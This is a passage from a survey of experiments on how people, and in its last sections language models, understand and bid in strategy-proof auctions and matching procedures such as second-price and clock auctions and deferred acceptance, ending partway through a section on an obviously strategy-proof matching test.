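Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tested menu descriptions on 200 people recruited online in February 2022. Participants first played ten rounds in which they and two computerised voters each voted for a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote won. Each participant had a most profitable number and earned less the further the winner was from it, so voting for that number was a dominant strategy. In the menu version, participants read that they could obtain either of the other two voters' numbers or any number between them, and that the obtainable number closest to their own vote would win.

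They then played ten rounds of a second-price auction against four computerised bidders, with bids of up to $5. In each game, a random half of the participants read the traditional description and the other half read the menu description. Neither description gave strategic advice.

| | Vote, traditional | Vote, menu | Auction, traditional | Auction, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful choices | 70% | 80% | 37% | 34% |
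| People truthful in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% | 13% | 10% |

(A bid counted as truthful if it was within ten cents of the bidder's value.)

The menu description clearly helped in the vote but made no difference in the auction, where average earnings were $3.40 under both descriptions. The gain in the vote may be somewhat overstated, because 11 people quit while reading the menu instructions and only 5 while reading the traditional ones. If those who quit were struggling the most, the remaining menu group was a little stronger.

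The menu description was also harder to follow. In the vote, 88 of the 100 people given the traditional description answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, compared with 68 of the 100 given the menu description. Those 68 voted truthfully 87 per cent of the time, while the other 32 did so 65 per cent of the time, about the same as people given the traditional description. Among people given the traditional description, those who made no comprehension mistakes voted truthfully hardly more often than those who did.

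The menu text may have failed in the auction for several reasons. The two auction texts contain nearly the same information in a different order, while the two voting texts describe different calculations. The menu text also seems to have misled some people into thinking they were in a first-price auction. Asked what a winner would pay, 18 of the 100 people who read it gave the winner's own bid, compared with 8 of those who read the traditional text. The difference is only marginally significant, but the menu text was meant to remove this confusion. Zhang points out that the menu text offers a choice between buying and not buying at a price the bidder doesn't know, and doesn't lead the bidder to compare possible bids. On this account, bidders have the same task under both texts and should perform equally well, although a null result is weak support for any particular explanation.

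### Deferred acceptance explained in five ways

The auction experiment could not show whether people failed to understand the incentive or understood it and did something else. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, measured the two separately. Their 542 participants were Cornell students in a laboratory and Americans who took part by live video. Each competed with three computerised participants for four prizes and submitted ten rankings for money. All of them played the same mechanism, deferred acceptance, after one of five introductions:

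- the traditional account of how the procedure works, with a program in which participants carried out the steps themselves
- the menu account, with full details of how to calculate the menu
- a short menu account, which said only that the other participants' rankings fix a set of obtainable prizes and that one receives the highest-ranked of them
- a textbook definition of strategy-proofness in everyday language
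- a few general sentences with almost no information

After the ten rounds, participants answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness. Some were abstract, such as whether a different list could have won them a particular prize. Others were practical, such as whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible must sometimes rank the best prize below another.

| Introduction | Score on strategy-proofness | Truthful rankings |
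|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Traditional account | 56% | 56% |
| Full menu account | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu account | 71% | 59% |

People could learn how the procedure works without understanding why truthful ranking is safe. Three-quarters of those given the traditional explanation could calculate their own result without a mistake on the first attempt, yet they scored about the same on strategy-proofness as people who had learned almost nothing. People given the full menu explanation did no better, although it contains the one-sentence argument, perhaps because the calculation obscured that argument. People understood strategy-proofness best when the explanation left out the calculation.

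Better understanding led only partly to better play. The short menu account raised the understanding score by 17 points over the minimal introduction and truthful ranking by 11, and patterns of play looked much alike in all five groups. Among people who scored below roughly 75 to 80 per cent, about half of the rankings were truthful, and a higher score within that range made little difference. Above that level, most people ranked truthfully 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An explanation that improves a poor understanding to a mediocre one may therefore not make people rank more truthfully.

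The threshold does not prove that understanding caused truthful play, because the test came after the rounds and people who reason carefully may do well on both. But answers to the practical questions predicted play much better than answers to the abstract ones, which suggests that people need to know what the property means for their own list.

### Telling people to be truthful

An organiser can state the incentive without explaining it. *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms* (Guillen and Hakimov, 2018) reports a field experiment that used top trading cycles with first-year economics students who had preferences over three topics. Telling the students that the mechanism was strategy-proof made them more truthful, while explaining in detail how it worked made them less truthful.

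For auctions, the main evidence comes from an experiment by Takehito Masuda and co-authors. *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment* (Serizawa, Shimada and Tse, 2024) later adopted its design. Three bidders compete for two identical units in a Vickrey auction, the version of the second-price auction for several units. Each bids separately for a first and a second unit, and the two highest of the six bids win. Winners pay their rivals' highest losing bids, one for each unit won. If one bidder offers 700 and 400 yen, a second offers 600 and 300, and a third offers 500 and 200, the first bidder wins one unit and pays 500 yen. Bidding one's value for each unit is a dominant strategy.

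In three of the five sessions, subjects also received a sheet of advice, which the experimenter read aloud. It said that bidders would earn the most by bidding their values whatever the others did, and invited them to consider whether this was true. Truthful bids rose from 21 to 47 per cent, while bids above value fell from 63 to 45 per cent and bids below value from 16 to 8 per cent.

Some subjects may have followed the advice only because an experimenter had given it. To measure this, Masuda and co-authors gave the same advice in an auction where it was false because winners pay their own bids. Truthful bids there rose only from 6 to 8 per cent. Subtracting this increase from the one in the auction where the advice was correct leaves a gain of 24 percentage points, which they attribute to the advice itself rather than to obedience.

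The small increase in that comparison shows that people will not follow advice that plainly costs them money, since almost anyone can see that a bidder who pays their own bid and bids their value earns nothing on every unit they win. It does not show that bidders who followed the advice in the Vickrey auction knew why it was right, because the advice does no visible harm there and a trusting bidder has no reason to resist it.

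Advice raised truthful bidding from 21 to 52 per cent among subjects with a perfect score on a quiz about the rules, taken before the auction, and from 20 to 36 per cent among the others. Knowing the rules made almost no difference without the advice, but it made people more willing to accept the advice, perhaps because they could check it. Serizawa and colleagues conclude from a comparison with their own data that advice mainly helps people who start with a weak grasp of strategy-proofness.

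An organiser whose advice is correct may not mind whether people follow it because they trust it or because they understand it. Participants have more reason to care, because trust doesn't protect them when an assurance is false, as it was for the medical graduates and advertisers mentioned earlier.

### A quiz instead of advice

Serizawa, Shimada and Tse tried to teach bidders the incentive to bid truthfully without advising them how to bid. They ran the two-unit auction for 20 rounds with 184 students at the University of Osaka in early 2022. Everyone first took a quiz on the rules, and most got a perfect score. Half then took a second quiz that contained hints. It put them in the position of a bidder with values of 700 and 400 yen and offered six pairs of bids, one of which was 700 and 400. For given rival bids, they had to say which pairs would make a profit, which would make a loss and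 which would earn the most. The last question described three sets of rival bids and asked which pair did best against all of them, and the only correct answer was the truthful pair.

The other half took a quiz of similar difficulty, for the same rewards, that never showed the truthful pair or asked for the best choice. Some subjects bid against two other students, and others bid against two robots, knowing that the computer drew the robots' bids at random between 10 and 1,000 yen. The table shows the share of truthful bids.

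| | Quiz without hints | Quiz with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human rivals | 25% | 49% |
| Robot rivals | 33% | 62% |

The hints raised truthful bidding by 24 points against humans and 28 points against robots, about as much as Masuda's advice. Both increases are highly significant. The hints worked from the first round, before any feedback. Against humans, they also cut the average distance between bid and value from 97 to 50 yen. Replacing humans with robots raised truthful bidding by 8 points without hints and 13 with them, but neither difference is significant.

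Serizawa and colleagues conclude that subjects bid untruthfully mainly because they don't understand strategy-proofness. The quiz is better evidence for this than direct advice, but it has the same problem. Subjects earned money for repeatedly picking out the pair of bids that matched the values, so some may have learned "bid your values" as a rule without seeing why it holds. Even in the most favourable condition, nearly two-fifths of bids were untruthful. Most of the subjects who took the quiz with hints answered every question correctly, but against human rivals even these subjects bid truthfully only 52 per cent of the time.

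### Why experience teaches slowly

An overbid in a second-price auction seldom changes the result, so most rounds give no sign that it was a mistake. Suppose a bidder in Kagel and Levin's auctions, where values ranged from $0 to $28.30, has a value of $20, faces four truthful rivals and bids $21. The overbid changes the result only when the highest rival value lies between $20 and $21, which happens in about 5 per cent of rounds, and the average loss in those rounds is about 50 cents. The bidder earns an average of 97 cents a round, compared with $1.00 from bidding truthfully. A bidder would need a long record and some care to notice that difference.

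Experiments have accordingly found little improvement from repetition. In Osaka, truthful bidding was no more common in the last ten rounds than in the first ten in any of the four groups. The only subgroup that improved was people who faced robots and had perfect scores on the quiz with hints, whose rate rose from 73 to 77 per cent. Serizawa and colleagues take this to mean that practice helps only those who already understand the incentive, which is plausible, but a four-point rise in one subgroup is weak evidence. David Cooper and Hanming Fang found that bidders learn from losses, but Harstad found no sign of this, and neither did Masuda and co-authors.

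Experience with a different format works better. Harstad found that people who had first bid in an English auction, where the price rises openly, then bid closer to their values in sealed-bid auctions. According to Zhang, Harstad attributes some of the improvement to a habit of considering prices one by one, but most of it to learning that overbidding leads to losses. Bidders learn this quickly in an English auction, because anyone who stays in past their value and wins loses money. This may also be part of what subjects learned from watching a passive clock.

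### Other motives for bidding too much

Some economists doubt that people overbid because they misunderstand the auction. Cooper and Fang have proposed that bidders might enjoy winning. Someone who would pay an extra dollar for that pleasure should bid a dollar above their value in every round, which fits the roughly constant markup in Kagel and Levin's data. But the same person should also stay in a clock auction until the price is a dollar above their value, and clock bidders mostly drop out at their value. A quiz about payoffs should not make winning less enjoyable, yet the Osaka quiz sharply reduced untruthful bidding. Enjoying winning also cannot explain bids below value, which made up a fifth of all bids in the Osaka group with human rivals and no hints.

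Spite is another possible explanation for untruthful bidding. A bidder who expects to lose can raise the price the winner pays by bidding more, at the risk of winning at a loss. This motive should disappear when the rivals are robots, but most of the untruthful bidding remained. But among people with perfect scores on the quiz with hints, those who faced robots were truthful 75 per cent of the time and those who faced humans 52 per cent, a significant difference. So some people who know how to maximise their profit may bid differently for reasons to do with their rivals, such as spite or uncertainty about what the others will do.

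A simpler experiment has no rival bidders, so subjects cannot be trying to beat or spite anyone. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the owner of an object names the lowest price they would accept, and a random draw sets the price. The owner sells at the drawn price if it is high enough and otherwise keeps the object. Naming one's true value is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in a second-price auction. Zhang reports that Timothy Cason and Charles Plott used this procedure with a card that everyone knew to be worth two dollars, and that five out of six subjects named a different price on their first decision.

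The remaining possibility is that people think a higher bid costs nothing because the winner pays someone else's bid. The simplest version of this explanation is wrong for the Osaka subjects. Both versions of the second quiz included cases in which a high bid led to a loss, and most subjects worked them out correctly. Those who took the version without hints still went on to place about half of their bids above value. They knew that an overbid could lose money but had not compared it, case by case, with a truthful bid.

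Bidders may also recognise the danger but underestimate it. Sotiris Georganas, Dan Levin and Peter McGee found that changing the payoffs from untruthful bids strongly affected behaviour in second-price auctions. Bidders who knew their dominant strategy would have had no reason to react, so the result suggests that people weigh a better chance of winning against a possible loss and misjudge the trade-off. This is also consistent with the slow learning, since losing three cents a round gives bidders little reason to reconsider.

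In matching procedures, where no one pays, the main alternative to misunderstanding as an explanation for false rankings is the wish to avoid disappointment. Dreyfuss and colleagues argued that some people deliberately rank falsely for this reason, and such people would be expected to keep doing so after they understand the rules. In the experiment with five introductions, people who scored well on the test of strategy-proofness nearly always ranked truthfully. The wish to avoid disappointment could therefore explain only a small share of the false rankings there, unless the people who felt it most strongly also did badly on the test.

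## Evidence from real auctions and matching markets

Laboratory subjects play for small sums and have minutes to learn the rules. People who apply to universities or hospitals have weeks, official advice and a career at stake, so they might make fewer mistakes. Researchers cannot observe what applicants want, so they have either asked them or looked for choices that no plausible preference could explain. None of the markets they studied ran an obviously strategy-proof format alongside an ordinary one, so the results show whether people still make mistakes when the stakes are high, but not how many of those mistakes a simpler format would prevent.

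### Asking medical graduates

American medical graduates find their residencies, or first hospital posts, through a clearinghouse. Since 1998 it has used a form of deferred acceptance in which the applicants propose. It is not exactly strategy-proof because of its provisions for couples, but Li estimates that an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false list. The clearinghouse prominently advises applicants to rank posts in their true order of preference.

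Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 graduating students from 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their rankings of residency programmes but before they knew the results. About 17 per cent said that their list was not their true order of preference. Five per cent said they had chosen it strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The other 11 per cent gave different reasons, often a partner, family or location. Many of them may have ranked the programmes in the order they wanted overall, but taken "preferences" to mean professional ones, so the 5 per cent is clearer evidence of misunderstanding.

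To check these answers, Rees-Jones also had the students predict how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each of their top four choices. These predictions matched the submitted order less closely among students who admitted giving a false list, as one would expect if the lists were false. The check cannot identify students who ranked falsely but denied it.

Students with better grades and test scores were less likely to report strategic ranking. Men and applicants to competitive specialties were somewhat more likely to, though the evidence for both differences is weak. Li also reports a later experiment by Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek, who had medical students submit rankings to the same algorithm for money soon after the real match. Because the experimenters set the students' preferences, they could identify every false list, and 23 per cent of the students submitted one.

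### Turning down a scholarship

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, detected mistakes without relying on what applicants say. Since 2014, Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have admitted students through a version of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship is prestigious and has no conditions, and nobody else sees the lists. An applicant who lists only the unfunded place, or ranks it above the funded one, has therefore almost certainly misreported.

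Of the 672 lists that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 130 (19 per cent) contained this mistake. The scholarships ranged from about $2,000 to more than $20,000 a year. Applicants had heard repeatedly that false rankings could only hurt them, and a warning appeared on screen if they left out one version of a programme.

Other explanations fit poorly. An applicant might leave out the funded place to save effort, but 11 per cent of the lists that contained both versions of a programme ranked the unfunded one higher. Applicants also don't seem to have disliked scholarships as such, since 8 per cent of the lists with several such programmes put the funded place first in one programme but not in another.

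Applicants whom no programme found acceptable were more than twice as likely to make the mistake as the rest. They might have been weaker reasoners, or might have thought they had no chance of a scholarship. Li's serial dictatorships, where priority scores were random, showed that poor prospects can cause false rankings even when ability plays no part. The Israeli applicants most often said that their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. Many did have slim chances, but the wish to improve their odds reflects a misunderstanding, because asking for a scholarship does not reduce anyone's chance of an unfunded place.

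These surveys also suggest that people under-report false rankings. Of 53 respondents who had demonstrably misranked a scholarship, only 29 admitted it. Rees-Jones's figures depend on self-reports, so they may be too low. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), the article Hassidim and his co-authors published, again concludes that false rankings are more common among weaker applicants.

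### The same mistake in college admissions

About 100,000 people apply for bachelor's degrees in Hungary each year. They can list a programme with a tuition waiver, without one, or both. The application fee depends on the number of programmes, so adding the waiver option for a programme already on the list is free. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11 per cent of applicants nevertheless passed up the chance of a waiver.

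In the Australian state of Victoria, applicants could list the same course at full fees, about A$17,000 a year, or at a reduced fee, typically about A$7,000. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, examined lists from 2007 that included a full-fee course but not its reduced-fee version. Applicants could list at most 12 courses, so the procedure was not fully strategy-proof, since someone with 13 acceptable courses had to decide which to omit. But leaving out the reduced-fee version while there is still room never helps.

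| Market | Applicants counted | Share who made the mistake | Share of mistakes that changed the applicant's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, psychology | 672 who listed an unfunded place with a funded twin | 19% | 2–8% |
| Victoria, all courses | 2,915 with room on their list who chose a full-fee course with a cheaper twin | 35% | 1–20% |
| Hungary, bachelor's degrees | All applicants | 11% | 12–19% |

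The last column gives ranges because nobody knows where an applicant would have ranked the missing option. For Israel and Victoria, researchers reran the admissions with that option just above the expensive version of the same program to get the lower figure, and at the top of the list to get the higher one.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

Most of these mistakes made no difference. Suppose Hill, Park and Lake are now large colleges that admit by exam score, with cut-offs of 90, 75 and 60. Dana scored 80 and likes Hill best, then Park, then Lake. Her true list gets her into Park, and so does a list that leaves out Hill. If she leaves out Park instead, she ends up at Lake, but she is less likely to make that mistake if she has a rough idea of the cut-offs.

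Artemov, Che and He (2022), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, develop a theory of this. They assume only that applicants come close to their best possible result when the market is large, which permits any mistake that barely worsens their result. As the number of applicants and places grows, the cut-offs become predictable. Almost every applicant may then submit a false list, yet almost all still get the best college that would admit them, as if everyone had been truthful.

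An example that Artemov and his co-authors adapt from Alvin Roth shows that, in a small market, an applicant's false list can change other applicants' placements without changing her own. Ann prefers Park, then Hill, then Lake. Ben and Cara both prefer Hill, then Park, then Lake. Each school has one place. Hill ranks Ann first, then Cara, then Ben, and Park ranks Ben first, then Cara, then Ann. If Cara lists only Lake, Ann gets Park and Ben gets Hill, their first choices. If Cara lists her true preferences, she displaces Ben from Hill, Ben displaces Ann from Park, and Ann displaces Cara from Hill. Park then rejects Cara, so she still ends up at Lake, while Ann and Ben get their second choices. Artemov and his co-authors prove that such chains become negligible in large markets if applicants' preferences and scores are varied enough and everyone has at least a small probability of ranking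 truthfully.

The Australian data support the idea that people take more care when a mistake matters. Applicants could revise their lists over several months. As time passed, more of them left out a cheaper course, but fewer ended up worse off as a result. People whose exam results were better than their earlier record suggested also made fewer harmful omissions, although their results qualified them for more courses.

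The theory applies only if applicants know their scores when they apply. It does not cover cities such as New York, where lotteries break ties between pupils after they have applied, because every applicant then has a real chance of getting into a popular school.

Harmless mistakes can become harmful when the rules change. A pupil who leaves out a college because its cut-off is too high may still leave it out after the college lowers the cut-off for pupils like her. Such mistakes also mislead officials who use old lists to predict the effect of a reform. In one set of simulations by Artemov and his co-authors, a forecast that assumed everyone would submit the same list after a reform put 40 per cent of applicants in the wrong place. A forecast that inferred preferences only from the colleges within each applicant's reach misplaced 4.5 per cent.

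### Mistakes that do cost

In Hungary, passing up a waiver changed the applicant's result in 12.3 to 18.7 per cent of cases, and those applicants lost $6,600 on average. The average mistake therefore cost about $800 to $1,200 and brought no benefit. If applicants had passed up only waivers they could not get, almost none of these mistakes would have been costly, so many applicants were evidently too pessimistic or too sure of their own forecasts.

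The 2018 draft of the study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, reports that these mistakes were more common among applicants with lower academic achievement, who had less chance of a waiver, and among applicants from better-off families, who needed it less. Costly mistakes therefore shifted some waivers from richer to poorer students. They also increased college attendance, because many poorer applicants listed only places with a waiver and would not have attended without one.

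A reform showed that making waivers harder to get caused more mistakes. In 2012 the government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, but left other fields largely unchanged. According to the same draft, mistakes in the affected fields more than quadrupled. The draft also reports that, among the programmes on their own lists, applicants were more likely to skip the waiver where it had been harder to get. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, report the same effect of selectivity.

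All these figures count only one kind of mistake. Researchers can't tell from the data when an applicant ranks a safe college above one they prefer, so the true rate of false ranking, and the total loss to applicants, may be much higher.

### Leaving out a long shot on purpose

Some people who skip an unlikely prize may be avoiding disappointment rather than making a mistake, as Dreyfuss and colleagues argued about Li's serial dictatorships. A small example shows how their explanation, expectations-based loss aversion, applies to school choice.

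Suppose an applicant values Hill at 100 points and Park at 60. Park is certain to admit her, and there is a 10 per cent chance that Hill will. Assume that each point above her expectations adds half a point of pleasure and each point below them takes away two.

| Result of the truthful list | Chance | Worth | Comparison with expectations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 10% | 100 | She gave Park a 90% chance, so she is 0.9 × 40 = 36 points ahead: +18 | 118 |
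| Park | 90% | 60 | She gave Hill a 10% chance, so she is 0.1 × 40 = 4 points behind: −8 | 52 |

The truthful list is worth 0.1 × 118 + 0.9 × 52 = 58.6 points on average. If she leaves out Hill, her favourite school, she expects Park, gets it and has 60 points, so leaving Hill out is the better choice. With a 50 per cent chance of Hill, the truthful list is worth 65 points, and including Hill would be the better choice.

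In this example, losses weigh four times as much as gains. If they weighed only twice as much, the truthful list would be worth 62.2 points and would be the better choice. In general, if her chance of getting into Hill is p, she should leave it out only if losses weigh more than 1 + 2/(1 − p) times as much as gains. When p is 10 per cent, that threshold is about 3.2, well above the estimated average of about two.

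The college data cannot distinguish applicants who fear disappointment from those who think an application is pointless, because both skip the same long shots. But the two groups should react differently to a larger prize. The formula does not include the gap in attractiveness between the schools, so an applicant who fears disappointment would still leave Hill off the list if it became ten times as attractive relative to Park. An applicant who skipped Hill because it hardly seemed worth the trouble should add it in that case. Explaining the rules should likewise change only the lists of people who had misunderstood them.

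*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2022) also tests the theory of disappointment, by changing when people get their news. In the experiment, 500 participants played ten simulated school-assignment problems in one of four versions of deferred acceptance. Either students or schools made the offers, and participants either submitted a list or responded step by step. A standard model predicts truthful behaviour in all four versions. Participants departed from truthful behaviour least when they received schools' offers one step at a time, as the theory of disappointment predicts. This result is ambiguous, because choosing between offers in hand also removes most of the need for contingent reasoning. The departures in particular problems were also often the ones the disappointment model predicted, which is harder to explain as simple confusion.

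*Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms* reports a narrower experiment, which used a choice with only two possible outcomes to remove other causes of untruthful ranking and varied only whether disappointment could affect the ranking. The effect was in the predicted direction but small and only marginally significant, which suggests that disappointment is a minor cause.

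### Paying more than the shop price on eBay

Ulrike Malmendier and Young Han Lee found a way to detect overbidding without knowing the bidders' values. In a 2011 study, they looked for auctions of goods that were also on sale at a fixed price on the same site. Their main example was a board game that two retailers offered on eBay for about $130 while other sellers were auctioning it.

A bid above $130 is a mistake whatever the game is worth to the bidder, because a retailer sells it for $130. Suppose someone values the game at $200 and bids $140. If the highest rival bid is $135, they win, pay $135 and gain $65, but they would have gained $70 by buying from the retailer. Bidding $130 and buying from the retailer after a loss is at least as good against every rival bid.

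The final price was above the fixed price in 42 per cent of the auctions, and in 48 per cent of a second sample with many kinds of goods. Only 17 per cent of the bidders ever bid above the fixed price, but the highest bidder wins, so a few such bidders are enough to push many final prices above it. If each of eight bidders had an independent 17 per cent chance of bidding above the fixed price, two or more would do so in about 41 per cent of auctions.

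Malmendier and Lee conclude that the bidders mostly overlooked the fixed price. This mistake differs from the one in the laboratory, where subjects misjudge what a higher bid does. An eBay bidder could understand the auction, bid what the game was worth to them, and still pay too much because they missed the retailer's listing.

### Late bids and proxy bidding

If every eBay bidder entered one maximum into the site's proxy bidding system and never changed it, the result would be a second-price auction, apart from the small bid increment. But the auction lasts for days, and bidders can see the current price and raise their maximum.

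Suppose you value a lamp at $50. A rival would pay up to $45 but has entered only $20 and raises their bid whenever they are outbid. If you enter $50 on the first day, the rival keeps raising until they reach $45, and you gain about $5. If you enter $50 in the last few seconds, the rival has no time to respond, so you pay about $20 and gain about $30. Against a rival who entered $45 at the start, waiting gains nothing, and your bid might arrive too late. Neither plan is best against both rivals, so bidding your value at the start is not a dominant strategy. As with bids spoken aloud, the problem is that a rival can react to what you do.

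Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels tested this explanation in 2002 by comparing eBay with Amazon, which then ran auctions under nearly the same rules. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time. Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid, so a rival could always reply. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40 per cent of computer auctions and 59 per cent of antiques auctions, compared with about 3 per cent on Amazon. Experienced bidders bid later than others on eBay but not on Amazon, which suggests they had learned to wait rather than procrastinated. The two sites had different users, but Roth and Ockenfels, with Dan Ariely, later found the same effect of the ending rule in a laboratory.

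A low early bid on eBay is not evidence that the bidder has missed a dominant strategy. A low final bid is not conclusive either, because the same item may be on sale again next week, and a buyer who can wait should bid less than the item is worth to them.

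## Language models as bidders

eBay's proxy system raises a buyer's bid by a fixed rule. A language model, a program that writes text in response to written instructions, can take over more of the decision. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had agents built on its Claude model buy and sell for about seventy people. Over a week, the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. If such agents bid in auctions, designers need to know whether the formats that are easy for people are also easy for the agents.

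Two studies from September 2026, by overlapping teams, examine how language models bid. Shah and colleagues, who reconstructed the human bids in Kagel and Levin's auctions, compare models with people across several formats. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, test whether changing the format or wording improves the models' bids. Most of the models in both studies date from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, so the reported errors are mainly those of older models. GPT-5 and other newer models bid almost exactly their value in the same sealed-bid auctions.

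### Putting models and people on one scale

In Shah and colleagues' auctions, three copies of the same model bid against one another. Each copy received the rules, its own value and an instruction to maximise its expected profit, then wrote a short plan and a bid. In some auctions the values were independent draws between $0 and $49. In others they were affiliated, as in Li's experiment, with each value the sum of a common amount of up to $29 and an individual amount of up to $20. The models had no results from earlier auctions to learn from.

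To compare formats, Shah and colleagues take the average distance between the actual bid and the bid that theory recommends, and divide it by the average recommended bid. In a second-price auction, the recommended bid is the bidder's value. If values average $24.50, an error of 10 per cent means bids differ from values by $2.45 on average. In a first-price auction with three bidders and independent values, the recommended bid is two-thirds of the value.

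The human figures on this scale are reconstructions, because published experiments seldom include individual bids. Shah and colleagues assume that each bid is roughly truthful, too high or too low. They take the share of each type from the published results and choose the size of the overbids to match another published figure. For Li's second-price auctions, they assume that half of the bids were truthful, 40 per cent were too high and 10 per cent were too low, with an average bid of 1.08 times the value.

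They then redrew the uncertain inputs 2,000 times. The estimated human error in Li's second-price auction was 9.3 per cent, with 95 per cent of the redraws between 6.8 and 11.7 per cent. This range reflects the uncertainty left by the published figures, not variation between people. Shah and colleagues therefore use the reconstructions only to compare formats and the direction of errors.

### Sealed bids and clocks

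| Format | People | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 38.2% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 54.9% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3% | 53.1% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Clock, exits shown, affiliated values | 3.5% | – | 5.7% | 0.8% | – | – |
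| Clock, exits hidden, affiliated values | 5.8% | – | – | 0.5% | 1.3% | – |

(A dash means fewer than ten usable bids.)

Bidding errors were smaller in the clock auction for every model that produced enough clock bids to judge. GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 per cent in the sealed second-price auction to under 1 per cent on either clock, a larger improvement than people show. The evidence for Claude and Gemini is thinner, with 46 usable bids each on a single version of the clock. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, produced ten clock bids, which were further from its values than its sealed bids were.

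GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, bid within 1.4 per cent of its value in both sealed second-price auctions. In the clock auction it wrote out the dominant strategy but did not complete the price-by-price procedure in any run, so Shah and colleagues have no clock bids for it. A bidder that can name the right exit price at the start gains little from being asked at each price whether to stay.

Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-4o's error varied with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. In the second-price auction with independent values, the error was 8.7 per cent at the standard temperature, 14.8 per cent at a lower one and 12.9 per cent at a higher one. First-price auctions were harder for the model than second-price ones at all three temperatures.

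People mostly bid too high in sealed second-price auctions, but most of the models tended to bid too low. Among bids with independent values that differed from the bidder's value by more than 2 per cent, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94 per cent of Llama's and all of Gemini's. About two-thirds of Claude's were too high, but with affiliated values Claude also mostly bid too low. A seller who used these models to predict revenue would expect prices below the second-highest value, whereas human bidders push prices above it.

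The older large models do resemble people in which formats they find hard. GPT-4o's errors have the same order as human errors in eight of the ten pairs of formats in the table. *Learning from synthetic labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a summary of an earlier version of the project, said that language models agree with the experimental literature. The 2026 version limits this claim to these orderings and proposes that designers use models to screen formats before they pay for a human experiment. Better models are less suitable for this, because a model that bids perfectly in every format can't show which format people will find difficult.

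GPT-4o did not improve over 15 rounds of second-price auctions with feedback. Its average error was 12.8 per cent in the first five rounds and 14.5 per cent in the last five. In simplified eBay auctions with a fixed end, the winning GPT-4o bidder last raised its maximum bid in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in 2 of 30. Roth and Ockenfels found a difference in the same direction between eBay and Amazon.

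### A clock that exists only in the instructions

Shah and colleagues also tested whether describing a clock auction is enough. The models again submitted one sealed bid, but were now told that it would be their automatic exit price in a simulated clock auction starting at zero. The winner and price depended on the bids exactly as before.

| Model | Error, standard wording | Error, clock wording | Bids within 2% of value |
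|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% → 22% |

The wording roughly halved the errors of GPT-4o and of Gemma, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. Claude's result is hardly an improvement, since small, regular underbids replaced its overbids and fewer of its bids were truthful. Gemini's error nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues say its bids were already the closest to truthful, which left little room for improvement, but that would explain only an unchanged error.

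They present the test as a prediction from human behaviour, since people bid better when a passive clock plays out their sealed bids. The parallel is loose because Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's subjects improved only after watching a clock, whereas the models bid once and saw no clock, so any gain came from the text.

### Live clocks in the second study

Zhu and colleagues ran second-price and clock auctions with three bidders and independent values between $0 and $49. In the clock auctions, bidders could not see when their rivals dropped out. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

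| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Overbids and underbids can cancel out in averages like these. Claude's sealed bids look nearly truthful on average, but they were typically about $2 above or below its value. The clock auction reduced this scatter too. For every model, losing bidders left within about $1.20 of their value on average, and no bidder stayed far past its value.

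Because the clock hid exits and the values were independent, the models could not have learned anything useful from their rivals. The single auctions correspond to the first round of the Berlin experiment, when live bidding helped people most. But like Li's original experiment, the comparison changes several features at once, so it does not show which of them matters.

### A matching procedure made of questions

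Zhu and colleagues also ran what they believe to be the first test, on people or machines, of an obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance. Four students competed for four schools with one place each. Every school gave students A and B priority over C and D, so the priorities contained no cycle and the step-by-step procedure for pairs could be used.

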